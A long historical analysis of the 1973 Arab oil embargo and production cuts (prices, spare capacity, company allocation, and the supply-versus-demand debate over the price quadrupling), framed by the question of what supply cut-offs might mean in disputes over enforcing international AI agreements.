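# The 1973 Arab oil embargo and what it suggests about supply cut-offs in AI disputes

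## Oil supply before October 1973 and the question for AI

In the 1973 Arab oil embargo, Arab oil-producing states refused to sell oil to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries in retaliation for their support of Israel in the war that began on October 6, 1973. The same producers also cut their total output. By January 1974 the official price of a barrel had risen about fourfold, and it stayed high after the embargo ended in March 1974. Several of these governments had tried an embargo before, in June 1967, but it collapsed within three months with little effect on its targets. Most of the difference between the two attempts comes from changes in the oil trade during the six years between them.

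### Concessions and posted prices

For most of the twentieth century, the states that had the oil granted concessions to foreign companies instead of running the industry themselves. These long contracts gave a company the right to find, pump and export the oil under a territory in return for payments to the government. Seven companies dominated the business. Five were American (Painter, 2012, *Oil and the American Century*), and the other two were British Petroleum and Royal Dutch Shell. They held many concessions jointly and moved much of the oil between their own subsidiaries, so a good deal of it never had an open market price.

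Producing governments therefore needed an agreed price per barrel on which to charge taxes and royalties. This official price was called the posted price. Through the 1960s it was $1.80, which gave the producing government about 99 cents a barrel, while the oil sold for between $1.30 and $1.50. A lower posted price meant lower government revenue, regardless of what buyers paid. The oil companies set the posted price. After they lowered it twice on their own authority, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in September 1960.

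OPEC had little power over prices in its first ten years, because oil was plentiful. By 1970 demand had caught up with supply, and the closure of the Suez Canal in 1967 had made it harder for the companies to work around any one producer. McFarland (2012) describes what followed, drawing on US diplomatic records of the period. Muammar Gaddafi's new government in Libya forced the companies to accept a higher posted price and raised its share of the profits from 50 to 55 percent. The sums were small (Libya's opening demand was $2.65 a barrel instead of $2.21), but other producers saw that the tactic worked. In the Tehran and Tripoli agreements of early 1971, the companies conceded substantial increases, phased in over several years. The US State Department urged them to be flexible because it feared that refusing would lead to nationalization.

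The producing states next demanded "participation", the right to buy a controlling stake in the companies that worked their fields. According to Painter, they owned less than a tenth of their own oil industries in 1970. But by mid-1973 the posted price had reached about $2.90, and the companies could no longer set it alone.

### Embargoes and production cuts

A state can withhold oil through an embargo or a production cut. An embargo is a refusal to sell to named countries, as Iraq did in June 1967 when it stopped shipments to the United States and Britain. A production cut lowers total output, which reduces supply to all buyers, including friendly ones. Libya's government temporarily halted all production that same month.

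Oil is fungible, meaning that a buyer can replace one supplier's oil with another's. A British refinery that loses its Kuwaiti crude can run Iranian crude instead, and the Kuwaiti crude can go to whoever used to buy the Iranian crude. An embargo on its own therefore mostly makes tanker voyages longer.

Rerouting cannot make up for a production cut, because there is less oil in total. Either other producers must pump more or buyers must use less. Pumping more requires spare capacity, which is output that producers could add quickly. American fields had about a million barrels a day of it in 1967. The short-run price elasticity measures the percentage change in use that follows a one percent change in price, before buyers can replace equipment. If it were −0.1, to take an illustrative figure, a 10 percent rise in price would reduce use by about 1 percent, because drivers would still own the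 same cars and households the same furnaces. With an elasticity that low, even a modest shortage can raise the price sharply if nobody has spare capacity to fill it.

### The embargo of 1967

On May 23, 1967, two weeks before the Six-Day War, American officials estimated the effects of losing Arab oil. Their estimates appear in *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a State Department volume of declassified records. Arab states were producing 9.6 million barrels a day, including 6.1 million from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. If all Arab production stopped, other producers could add 1.6 million barrels a day at once and about 4 million within six months, well over half of it from North America. Europe would get about 3.9 million of the 7.5 million barrels a day it imported and would pay about two-thirds more per barrel. The officials thought the world could tolerate the loss of two major Middle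 Eastern producers and the Suez Canal, unless the two were Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

Arab oil ministers met in Baghdad on June 4 and 5, 1967, and resolved to deny oil to any country that took part in aggression against an Arab state. War broke out on the second day of the meeting, and on June 6 Cairo radio began falsely claiming that American aircraft had joined the Israeli attacks. Iraq cut off oil to the United States and Britain that day, and the other main Arab producers followed. Some of them also cut off West Germany. According to Brookings' *The 1967 War and the “oil weapon”*, the market lost at most 1.5 million barrels a day between June and August. The United States raised its output by about 1 million barrels a day, and Venezuela and Iran made up the rest. New supertankers, large enough not to need the Suez Canal, carried oil around Africa.

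Some oil also got around the embargo. State Department records show that in August Libya's oil minister told American diplomats that direct exports to West Germany had resumed, on condition that the company kept quiet about them. He also said Libya was encouraging indirect shipments to the United States and Britain through Canada and Ireland. The West German government did not ask where oil arriving by pipeline came from, and importers could declare it simply as "Arab State" oil. The amir of Kuwait proposed changing tanker manifests so that his oil could reach the countries he was embargoing. BP and Shell thought this a mistake, and the British Foreign Office agreed, as a matter of "prudence rather than ethics".

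These governments needed to be seen supporting the Arab cause but could not afford to lose the revenue. Iran and Venezuela, which belonged to OPEC but were not Arab, refused to join and sold more oil. On September 1 the Arab heads of state, meeting in Khartoum, called for oil exports to resume. In return, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Libya promised Egypt and Jordan $378 million a year. The oil historian Daniel Yergin, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *The Revenue Effect of Oil Embargoes*, judged that the biggest losers were the countries that had imposed the embargo. The following January the same three producers founded the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries (OAPEC), largely because they wanted the states that depended on Arab oil for income to make the decisions about it. Other Arab states, including Egypt and Syria, joined later.

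The 1967 embargo failed because oil reached the embargoed countries by other routes and American wells covered the shortfall. The second reason probably matters more for understanding 1973. Rerouting worked in 1973 too. The economist Joel Darmstadter, writing in Resources, finds that it spared the embargoed countries any major disruption and that the real damage came from the price. But importers no longer had the spare American capacity. The 1967 embargo was also too short to show whether American producers could have kept up the extra output through a winter.

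### What had changed by 1973

American oil production peaked in 1970 while consumption kept rising. A month into the crisis, the National Petroleum Council, an industry body, wrote *Emergency Preparedness for Interruption of Petroleum Imports into the United States* (1973) for the Interior Department. According to the report, the country had enough spare capacity until 1967 to more than make up for a loss of imports, but by 1973 it had none. In 1970 it imported 3.4 million of the 14.9 million barrels it used each day. Demand grew by another 2.8 million barrels a day over the next three years, and foreign oil met all of the increase.

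The council blamed environmental rules, regulated gas prices and delays to nuclear plants, as oil executives might be expected to, but other sources support its figures. Painter reports that imports rose from 23.2 percent of US oil supply in 1970 to 36.3 percent in 1973, and Darmstadter's series shows a rise from 22 percent in 1965 to 37 percent in 1973. Stocks were also low. In late October 1973, stocks of the main fuels were 71 million barrels below normal, a gap equal to about four days of national consumption.

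The world still had some spare capacity, but little of it lay outside the Middle East, whose share of world production had risen from 7 percent in 1950 to 40 percent in 1973. The United States used to keep wells in reserve for emergencies, and Washington hoped that Saudi Arabia would take over that role. The plan was awkward because Saudi Arabia was now one of the countries most likely to cut off importers' oil.

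There is some dispute about how much the tight market explains. In the collection by Bösch and Graf (2014), *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, the historian Nuno Luis Madureira describes the view of economists who treat it as the true cause of the price rise. They hold that an oil cut-off in 1973 would have failed, as the one in 1967 did, if spare capacity had still existed. Another school emphasizes ownership. When companies ran the fields, governments competed to have more oil pumped because each barrel brought in tax. As governments took control of the fields, they began to think of oil left in the ground as savings, so a production cut no longer looked like a pure loss. The two explanations are more compatible than their advocates tend to allow, because the change in ownership made sellers more able to bear a cut that the tight market made painful for buyers.

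Western Europe and Japan depended on imported oil far more than the United States did. Painter gives oil's share of their energy use and the origin of their imports. *Energy Problems in Transport*, a white paper from Japan's MLIT, gives the share of Japan's oil that came from abroad. The nearest equivalent for Europe is Clark's figure of 89 percent for OPEC's share of European crude. No OPEC member was European, so Europe must have imported at least that much.

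| | Oil as a share of energy use, 1972 | Imports as a share of oil supply, 1973 | Share of oil imports from the Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45.6% | 36.3% | roughly 40% (Arab states only) |
| Western Europe | 59.6% | at least 89% | about 80% |
| Japan | 73% | 99.7% | about 80% |

The 40 percent for the United States is an estimate. It is based on the National Petroleum Council's expectation that the loss of Arab oil would reach 3 million barrels a day by the end of 1973, and on its earlier forecast of 7.4 million barrels a day of total imports for early 1974. The figure of 83 percent that some accounts give for the Middle East's share of American oil imports in 1972 is almost certainly wrong. The Nixon Foundation's *Oil Issues in the Mideast* (2015) reports that the region met 11.7 percent of US oil requirements in 1971. Imports were already 23 percent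 of supply in 1970, so the region provided at most half of them. The main target of the embargo was therefore the least exposed of the three. Its allies, several of which the Arab states had no particular quarrel with, had much more to lose from a production cut.

### The question for AI

A similar problem could arise over artificial intelligence. In an AI enforcement dispute, a group of states decides that one of them has broken an agreement to limit AI and penalizes it, and the penalized state may retaliate. If it makes something the others need for their own AI systems, such as specialized chips, it can stop selling it to them. A chokepoint holder is a state that controls so much of a needed input, or of its route, that buyers cannot quickly replace it. No Arab producer was a chokepoint holder in 1967, when American wells could cover the lost supply, but Saudi Arabia was close to being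 one by 1973. Before penalizing a country, states that want to enforce an AI agreement would need to know whether it is a chokepoint holder and whether anything oil importers did after 1973 would help them hold out.

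## The production cuts and the embargo, October 1973 to March 1974

On October 17, 1973, in the second week of the war, Arab oil ministers met in Kuwait and agreed to cut output by at least 5 percent a month until Israel withdrew from the territories it had occupied in 1967 and the Palestinians regained their "legal rights". The Gulf producers had raised the posted price the day before without the companies' consent. *The Current State of the Arab Oil Embargo* (1973), which CIA analysts wrote a week later, sets out the terms. Friendly countries that gave the Arabs "effective material help" would keep their usual supplies, while countries that used their own armed forces to aid Israel would get nothing. Each government could apply the decision as it saw fit.

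The production cuts were the moderate option. Iraq's minister wanted the Arab states to nationalize American oil companies, and he left when the others refused. Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, later recalled that King Faisal still hoped the United States would stay out of the fighting, so the ministers kept a full embargo in reserve.

### The embargo and the deeper cut

On October 19 President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in emergency aid to Israel, and the next day Saudi Arabia stopped all oil exports to the United States. McFarland cites an October 23 telegram in which the American ambassador, James Akins, reported that King Faisal made the decision only after learning of the aid request. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst, attributes the decision to the American airlift of arms to Israel, which was already under way. Senior officials in Washington had doubted that Faisal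 would cut off the oil. On October 16 the CIA's director, William Colby, told colleagues that the king tended to get emotional and then calm down.

Nixon's aid request cannot explain all of the embargoes, because Abu Dhabi cut off the United States on October 18, the day before he made it. Libya followed on October 19, Saudi Arabia and Algeria on October 20, and Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Dubai on October 21. These dates come from press reports collected in *Protecting the U.S. Petroleum Market Against Future Denials of Imports* (Mendershausen and Nehring, 1974), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon. OAPEC as a body never announced an embargo of the United States. Saudi Arabia's decision mattered most, because the country supplied about half of the oil the United States imported directly from Arab countries.

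Historians disagree about how much of this the producers had planned. Some accounts describe a secret accord of August 23, 1973, when President Anwar Sadat of Egypt met Faisal in Riyadh. Riedel writes that Sadat asked the king, months before the war, to prepare to use oil as a weapon. Research in American archives, the Arab press and interviews in the Gulf suggests instead that there was no agreed plan, and that the main producers tried to avoid a total embargo until late in the second week of fighting, when the course of the war and pressure from other Arab governments left them little choice. Both accounts could be true. Faisal may well have promised Sadat that he would use oil in some form, but governments with a detailed plan would probably not have announced their embargoes on four different days, or agreed on a 5 percent cut that most of them raised to 10 percent within a week.

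Saudi Arabia's cut was larger still, though its size depends on the starting point. The kingdom first cut output by 10 percent, or 820,000 barrels a day. It then subtracted the 800,000 barrels a day that had been reaching the United States directly or through refineries in other countries. It also cancelled an increase of 700,000 barrels a day that Aramco, the American-owned company that pumped its oil, had planned for November. CIA analysts counted all three and put the reduction at about 25 percent of planned output, which was 8.9 million barrels a day. Without the cancelled increase, the reduction was about 20 percent of output before the cuts.

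On October 31 a news agency dispatch, reprinted in Dawn's *Arab oil exports* (2023), reported that Saudi Arabia was cutting output by another 5 percent. Four days later the ministers met again in Kuwait, and on November 5 the CIA (1973) reported, in an update of its October paper, that they had announced a common cut of 25 percent from September output. Ten countries took part, according to Time's *The Arabs' New Oil Squeeze*. The new figure was not a large increase, because the CIA had already expected the October announcements alone to bring Arab output in November to 22 percent below September's. It mainly brought Kuwait, Libya and Algeria, where the agency had expected cuts of 10 to 15 percent, up to the Saudi level.

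By December, Arab oil output had fallen *by* about 25 percent from its September level, or 5 million barrels a day. Some popular accounts wrongly say it fell *to* 25 percent of that level, which would have removed about 15 million barrels a day, roughly a quarter of world production.

### Friendly, neutral and embargoed countries

A CIA memorandum of November 23 described how the producers were dividing their customers into three groups (CIA, 1973). Friendly countries could buy as much Arab oil as they had averaged in the first nine months of 1973, or in a few cases as much as they had bought in September if that was higher. Embargoed countries could buy none. Neutral countries, including Japan and most of Western Europe, had to share what was left.

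The embargo covered only a few countries. By October 24, according to the CIA, all the Arab producers had cut off the United States, and Algeria, Iraq and Kuwait had also cut off the Netherlands. Other producers soon cut off the Netherlands too, and an Arab summit in November added Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa to the embargo.

Records from the time contradict the longer lists of embargoed countries in many summaries, such as Origins' *The Yom Kippur War and the OPEC Oil Embargo*, which includes Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The first Saudi list of friendly countries consisted mostly of Muslim states in Asia and Africa, but it also included France, Spain and, "for the moment", the United Kingdom. British diplomatic files, summarized in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Oil affairs in Saudi Arabia*, record that Saudi Arabia was willing to make up British supplies. Japan was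 not on the friendly list, which exposed it to the production cut, but it was not embargoed. Canada may appear on the longer lists because the Saudis were tracking crude sent to Canadian refineries that shipped products to the United States. Iran, Venezuela, Nigeria and Indonesia sold oil to the United States throughout the embargo, contrary to Origins' claim that it stopped all American imports of OPEC oil.

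Neutral countries at first lost much less than 25 percent of their Arab oil, because the oil withheld from the United States and the Netherlands covered most of the production cut. The CIA's estimates of 1973 trade allow a rough calculation. Arab producers exported about 18.6 million barrels a day, so a 25 percent cut would remove 4.65 million. Ending sales to the United States and the Netherlands would cover 3.05 million of that, leaving 1.6 million to be cut from other customers. If Britain and France kept their full 3.7 million, the remaining countries, which had bought 11.85 million, would lose about 13.5 percent of their Arab oil. Each further cut of 5 percent in Arab exports would take nearly 8 percent more, because they would bear the whole cut. The true figures would be somewhat worse, since Spain and several Muslim countries also had full supplies.

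In October, CIA analysts forecast a similar pattern. They assumed that the cuts would continue at 5 percent a month and that importers would neither share oil nor draw on their stocks. American consumption would fall to 90 percent of its current level after three months and stay there after six, because the United States would already be receiving no Arab oil. Western European consumption would fall to 89 percent after three months and 79 percent after six, and Japanese consumption to 87 percent and then 82 percent.

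The producers understood that the production cut threatened America's allies more than America. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a meeting in December 1973, Yamani told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that what the Arabs could do to the United States was nothing compared with what they could do to Europe or Japan. The CIA believed the producers hoped that these more vulnerable countries would press Washington on their behalf.

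### How the restrictions ended

The producers began to relax the cuts after two weeks at the 25 percent level. On November 18 they exempted most European countries from the 5 percent cut due in December. On December 8, however, the ministers met in Kuwait and decided, contrary to what most observers expected, to resume the monthly cuts in January, according to the CIA's *International Oil Developments* (1973). They also lengthened the list of friendly countries.

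On December 25 the producers reversed themselves again and said they would raise output by 10 percent in January instead of cutting another 5 percent. The CIA (1973) estimated that this would add about 2 million barrels a day. That is 10 percent of September output and would have reduced the overall cut from 25 percent to about 15 percent. By January 4 the CIA (1974) had concluded that the producers were phasing out the oil weapon.

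In his December meeting with Kissinger, Yamani described the production cut and the embargo as separate measures with different conditions for ending them. The producers would restore output to September levels on a timetable that matched Israel's withdrawal from occupied territory. To lift the embargo, they needed only a "justification" they could give the Arab public. Belaid Abdesselam, the Algerian minister at the same meeting, said that production cuts were Yamani's problem and that he himself wanted high production and high prices.

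Neither condition held for long. Output began to rise in January, before Israel had withdrawn from any territory. *Saudi Position on Lifting the Oil Embargo* (Saunders, 1974), compiled for Kissinger from diplomatic telegrams, shows that the Saudi terms for ending the embargo also changed repeatedly. In early November Faisal required a full Israeli withdrawal to the pre-1967 borders, the restoration of Palestinian rights and the realization of Arab rights in Jerusalem. On November 26 Prince Fahd told the Americans that an agreed schedule for withdrawal would be enough, and perhaps even a private Israeli assurance. In late December the Saudis asked only that the Egyptian and Israeli armies separate along the Suez Canal. Egypt and Israel agreed to this on January 18, and two days later the Saudi foreign minister said the king wanted to lift the embargo at once, whatever the other Arab states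 did.

The embargo stayed in place for another eight weeks. Yamani argued that Saudi Arabia could not act without the other oil ministers. President Hafez al-Assad of Syria then visited Faisal and asked him to wait until Israel had made a similar agreement with Syria, and on February 3 the Saudis told Washington that they had found no support for lifting the embargo before such an agreement. In Vienna on March 18, ministers from seven Arab countries nevertheless suspended the embargo of the United States, more than two months before Israel and Syria reached an agreement. Libya and Syria voted against the suspension, and Libya was still refusing to sell to the United States that autumn. The embargo of the Netherlands lasted until July.

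According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo*, the producers softened their demands when the measures failed to bring quick results, and that softening then ended the embargo. This account fits the Saudi telegrams fairly well, although it leaves out Syria's success in delaying the end. By March Israel had pulled back from the canal, but it still held nearly all the land whose return the ministers had demanded in October.

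### How much oil the world lost

Estimates of the lost supply range from about 2 million to 5 million barrels a day. They differ mostly because they use different months and starting points, and because only some count the extra oil that other countries pumped.

The gross loss includes only the fall in Arab output. September output was 20 million barrels a day by the CIA's count and 20.5 million by Time's. In its December note, the CIA put January supplies about 3 million barrels a day below September's, even after the increase of 2 million from December. The December shortfall must therefore have been about 5 million, which matches the announced cut of 25 percent.

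Measuring the loss from September's output makes it look smaller than it was to importers whose demand was still growing. Before the war, Arab producers had planned to pump 21.7 million barrels a day in January and to add about 200,000 more each month until June, according to tables the CIA (1973) drew up on December 21. Compared with the January plan, the loss was over 4 million barrels a day, or about 11 percent of the oil in international trade.

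The net loss allows for the extra oil from other producers. A table the CIA (1974) compiled in March 1974 lists the Western Hemisphere's output and its share of the world total. These figures imply that the world produced about 57.9 million barrels a day in September and 55.8 million in January. Using the unrounded totals, the drop was about 2.2 million barrels a day, or just under 4 percent. Because the CIA rounded the shares, the true drop could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.4 million.

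| What fell | Compared with | Loss, barrels a day | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab output, December 1973 | September output | about 5 million | 25% of Arab output |
| Arab output, January 1974 | September output | about 3 million | 15% of Arab output |
| Oil supply, January 1974 | output projected before the war | over 4 million | 11% of traded oil |
| World output, January 1974 | September output | about 2.2 million | just under 4% of world output |

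Other producers therefore replaced about 800,000 barrels a day of the lost oil. Only 125,000 of that came from the Western Hemisphere, where American wells alone had added about a million barrels a day in 1967. If other producers were already pumping that much extra in December, the worst month, the net loss then was about 4.2 million barrels a day, or 7 percent of world output.

Some observers doubted at the time that the producers had cut as much as they announced, and some economists still do. Time's *From Output Squeeze to Price Embargo* cited a report in The Economist that tanker loadings in the Persian Gulf in late November and early December were 23 to 43 percent higher than a year before. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gulf output had grown so much over that year that even a deep cut from the September level could leave it close to the 1972 level. Iran, which took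 no part in the cuts, also loaded its tankers in the Gulf, and the figures covered only a few weeks, as Time acknowledged. Still, they are hard to reconcile fully with a 25 percent cut, and the CIA's numbers were estimates too. The announced cuts are probably best treated as an upper limit on the actual cuts.

### How the oil companies spread the loss

Arab governments could refuse to load a tanker but could not stop one at sea from changing course, so they depended on the international oil companies to keep their oil out of the United States. The most important were Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Standard Oil of California, which owned Aramco. Mendershausen and Nehring found that the Arab governments expected the companies to police the embargo, and that the companies, which stood to lose their concessions, generally complied. The Saudis also checked destinations more closely than anyone had in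 1967. Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, let a reporter see a folder of computer records on the destination of every Saudi shipment, including those to refineries in Trinidad, Puerto Rico and Canada.

Saudi Arabia made one secret exception. In December Yamani began arranging fuel for the US Sixth and Seventh Fleets. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State* (1974) records his account that the only other Saudis who knew were the king and Yamani's deputy, and that no books in the kingdom were to show the deliveries. By January 21 the deliveries had stopped.

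The companies obeyed the embargo on Arab oil but were free to move oil from other countries. The journalist Anthony Sampson describes how they did it in *The Reckoning*. Exxon worked out how to cut every customer's supply by about the same proportion, using a computer system that tracked 500 tankers among 65 countries. Shell's board called its version of this rule "equal misery". Shell trebled deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, while Arab oil that would have gone to the Dutch could go elsewhere in Europe. Shell told the Dutch parliament that the country ended up no shorter of oil than the average importer.

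The Dutch import figures support Shell's account. About two-thirds of the crude oil entering the Netherlands before the embargo came from Arab countries, and much of it went on to other parts of Europe as crude or refined products. In the first quarter of 1974, Dutch crude imports were only 6 percent below their earlier level. The fall was 14 percent if December, the worst month, is included. American crude imports fell by a third.

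| Imports, million barrels a day | Before the embargo, 1973 | January to March 1974 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, crude oil | 2.1 | about 2.0 | −6% |
| United States, crude oil | 3.6 | 2.4 | −33% |
| United States, crude oil and products | 6.16 | 5.26 | −15% |
| – directly from Arab countries | 1.01 | 0.06 | −94% |
| – from all other countries | 5.16 | 5.20 | +1% |

Surprisingly, the United States gained almost no replacement oil (last row). Its imports from Iran doubled, to about 400,000 barrels a day, and Indonesia also sent more, but Canada sent 177,000 barrels a day less. The loss was bearable because the United States still produced most of its own oil. Sampson puts the fall in its total supply at 7.4 percent, compared with the 12 percent that officials forecast in October.

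That forecast included Arab oil that reached the United States as products from foreign refineries. Counting those products, the CIA put American dependence on Arab oil at about 2 million barrels a day in mid-October. This was about a third of imports, somewhat less than the 40 percent estimate based on the National Petroleum Council's expectations for the end of the year.

American policy partly explains why the embargo seemed to work on the United States but not on the Netherlands. Federal price controls limited what companies could charge for oil landed in the United States, so the same cargo earned much more in Europe or Japan. The economist Alan Greenspan, quoted in Time's *Facing the Shortage Alone*, saw considerable evidence that companies had diverted fairly large amounts of oil for this reason. A federal allocation program also required refiners to sell any crude above their allotment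 to competitors at controlled prices, which gave them little reason to import more. Mendershausen and Nehring add that the government never told American companies to put their home market first. Nobody has separated the effect of these policies from that of the embargo, so the fall of a third in crude imports is a poor measure of what an embargo can do alone.

Spreading the loss also meant that countries on the friendly list did not get all the oil the Arab producers had promised them. The CIA calculated in December that the expected January shortfall of 3 million barrels a day was roughly what the United States and the Netherlands would lose under a strictly enforced embargo. If those two countries had absorbed the whole shortfall, other importers could have had as much oil as in September. Instead, the companies supplied Rotterdam by giving other customers that much less.

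On October 21, Britain's prime minister, Edward Heath, summoned the heads of BP and Shell to his country house and insisted that they keep Britain fully supplied. The government owned half of BP, but BP's chairman, Eric Drake, said he would obey only if Heath told him in writing which countries should go short instead, and Heath backed down.

Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who analyzed the companies' conduct for a Senate subcommittee, said that in the Netherlands they had "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent". He also thought the small number of companies had made the embargo easier to impose, because Saudi Arabia had to give orders to only four firms. If it had been selling to a hundred buyers with independently owned tankers, some of the oil would probably have reached the United States, as it did in 1967.

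The companies were also lucky that the crisis was short. Through the winter they could send Europe the remaining Arab oil and leave most Venezuelan oil to the United States, which was close to the normal pattern of trade. Sampson points out that if the monthly cuts had continued, the companies would have had to choose between letting Europe go seriously short and taking Venezuelan oil from American customers. The producers eased the cuts at Christmas, before they had to make that choice.

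## Why the price of oil quadrupled

On October 16, 1973, the day before the first production cut, the six Persian Gulf members of OPEC (Abu Dhabi, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia) raised the posted price of oil by 70 percent. They more than doubled it on December 23, two days before the Arab producers agreed to restore part of their output. Iran took no part in the embargo or the cuts, yet it pressed for a larger price increase than Saudi Arabia did. Economists still disagree about how much of the rise was due to the lost supply.

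### The October and December decisions

When the oil companies and the producing states made their 1971 agreements, they did not foresee how far the dollar would fall or how fast inflation and oil demand would rise. *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (Barsky and Kilian, 2002) reports that the posted price of Saudi light crude, the benchmark grade, rose only from $2.29 in June 1971 to $2.90 in February 1973. It was $3.01 when talks on a new agreement opened on October 8. The CIA reported that the Gulf states first asked for double that, $6.02. While the companies were preparing a counteroffer, the governments announced a posted price of $5.12 and told the companies to take it or leave it.

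The governments had good reason to think buyers would pay. In *The Seven Sisters*, Anthony Sampson reports that some independent companies were already offering $5 a barrel for the share of the oil that governments sold directly. Jamshid Amouzegar, the Iranian minister in the talks, told him a year later that the companies had become "a little panicky about not getting oil for their customers".

The $3.65 that some chronologies give as the price on October 16 is a market price, not the posted price of $5.12. The governments also ruled that the posted price would from then on be 140 percent of the market price, and $5.12 divided by 1.4 is about $3.65. The CIA's table of actual sales lists Saudi crude at $3.65 on October 16, up from $2.80 at the start of the month.

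Most oil was still not sold on an open market, so auctions of state-owned oil gave the best indication of what buyers would pay. In December Iran offered 470,000 barrels a day on six-month contracts and received bids of up to $17.40 a barrel, nearly five times the October 16 price of Iranian crude. Nigeria, which was selling 300,000 barrels a day of higher-quality oil, reportedly had a bid of $16.80 from an American company. The two lots together were less than 1.5 percent of world output, and a refiner short of oil will pay far more per barrel for its last few cargoes than for its whole supply. The CIA expected the producers to cite the bids at their next meeting, but not to ask for close to $17.

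That meeting opened in Tehran on December 22. The CIA called the outcome a compromise between the Shah of Iran, who favored an increase of $5.50 a barrel, and Yamani, who had reportedly suggested $1.25. These figures probably refer to government revenue, because the posted price rose by more than either, from $5.12 to $11.65. The MIT economist Adelman (1990), in *The first oil price explosion 1971-1974*, puts the governments' tax at $3 a barrel before the decision and $7 after it, an increase of $4, which is between the two proposals. Amouzegar announced the new posted price as $11.60, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Iran* (1973), part of an American protest to Iran.

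The posted price in January 1974 was $11.65, 3.9 times what it had been at the start of October. The price buyers paid took longer to rise as far. Under the 140 percent rule, a posted price of $11.65 would imply a market price of about $8.30. By the end of 1974, according to Adelman, Saudi light cost about $11, which is 3.9 times the October 1 market price. The CIA estimated that the December decision alone would add $10 billion to American import costs in 1974, $23 billion to Western Europe's and $8 billion to Japan's.

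### What a shortage alone could do to the price

The short-run price elasticity gives a rough idea of how much of this the lost oil could explain. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then

new price ÷ old price = (new quantity ÷ old quantity)^(1 ÷ elasticity).

If the elasticity of demand is −0.1, the price of oil has to rise by about 70 percent before buyers cut their purchases enough to match a 5 percent shortfall, since 0.95 to the power of −10 is about 1.7.

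| Shortfall | Price multiple at an elasticity of −0.1 | Price multiple at an elasticity of −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 7.5% | 2.2 | 4.8 |

Halving the elasticity squares the price multiple, so a small error in the elasticity greatly changes the predicted price. The size of the shortfall is also debatable. *Historical Oil Shocks* (Hamilton 2010) calculates that Arab output in November 1973 was 4.4 million barrels a day below September's, a drop equal to 7.5 percent of world output. For a loss of that size to quadruple the price, the elasticity would have to be about −0.06, which is low but not absurd.

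However, the 7.5 percent leaves out the extra oil that other producers pumped, and the Arab producers soon eased their cuts. Hamilton finds that world output over the six months after September averaged 2.3 million barrels a day less than in September, a drop of about 4 percent. With this smaller drop, the elasticity would have to be about −0.03. The shortage was somewhat larger if measured against the demand importers had expected that winter.

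The highest Iranian bid in the December auctions was 4.8 times the October 16 market price. The formula gives the same multiple for a 7.5 percent shortfall at an elasticity of −0.05. The exact match is luck, since the auctions covered so little oil, but the calculation shows that bids this high did not require a very large shortage.

A shortage cannot explain the October 16 increase, because nobody had cut output yet. It also cannot explain why the price stayed high. In the formula, the price returns to its old level as soon as the oil does. Even if the oil never returned, the effect would shrink as buyers replaced their cars and furnaces. *Energy Prices, Inflation, and Recession, 1974-75* (Mork and Hall, 1979) uses a long-run elasticity of about −0.3 for energy as a whole. At that elasticity, a permanent loss of 7.5 percent would raise the price by only about 30 percent.

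### Lost supply or strong demand

James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, is the best-known advocate of the view that political events in the Middle East caused the major oil shocks. He argues mainly from history, comparing each large rise in the oil price since the Second World War with monthly production figures and the events of the time.

Hamilton accepts that oil was likely to become more expensive in the 1970s anyway. American production was declining, the dollar had lost value and interest rates were below inflation. Between August 1971 and August 1973, American producer prices rose by 42 percent for lumber and 19 percent for nonferrous metals, but by only 10 percent for crude oil. But he concludes that the war largely determined when Arab producers cut output and by how much. If their motive had been economic, he argues, non-Arab producers should have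 cut output too, but Iran increased its production.

He also argues that the most militant Arab states, some of which had no oil to sell, seemed to be leading the embargo. This is less persuasive, because Saudi Arabia, the largest Arab producer, made one of the deepest cuts, while Iraq, one of the most militant states, ignored the cuts. The CIA thought Iraq could not afford to lose the revenue, and Iraqi leaders believed the cuts would make enemies for the Arab cause. Hamilton also records an objection from Lutz Kilian, who thinks Saudi and Kuwaiti output was unusually high in September 1973 and would have fallen somewhat without an embargo.

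Barsky and Kilian attribute most of the rise in oil prices to demand. In August 1971 the United States stopped converting dollars into gold, which removed a restraint on how much money its central bank, the Federal Reserve, could create. The money supply grew rapidly in the United States and other industrial countries, and the boom that followed raised the prices of many raw materials. Scrap metal nearly doubled in price in the year before October 1973, and lumber nearly doubled between 1971 and 1974, although there is no sign that either was hard to produce.

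Barsky and Kilian argue that the price of oil lagged behind the prices of other materials because producers sold oil under contracts that fixed its price years ahead. Buyers wanted more oil at this low price, and OPEC at first supplied it, raising output from 29.9 million barrels a day in January 1973 to 32.7 million in September. By then, Saudi Arabia and Iran had almost no spare capacity. When the oil-producing governments broke the contracts in October, the price jumped to the level that balanced supply and demand, and buyers took less oil. Barsky and Kilian show that ending a price ceiling would raise the price and reduce output, just as a supply cut would.

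Prewar sales support the first part of this argument. According to the CIA's table, the market price of Saudi crude rose by 31 percent between January 1 and October 1, 1973. Libyan crude, which contains less sulfur, rose by 78 percent, from $3.28 to $5.85. Hamilton's figure of 10 percent for crude oil leaves out much of this pressure because it is based on American prices, which federal controls held down.

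Barsky and Kilian are less convincing on the production cuts. They point out that the Arab states were considering an embargo by July 1973, and that they lifted it once the price was high enough, without achieving their political aims. But an end to fixed prices would have affected every producer, yet only Arab producers cut their output. They also write that half of the price increase came well before the embargo, but most of that half came on October 16, two days before Abu Dhabi imposed the first embargo on the United States.

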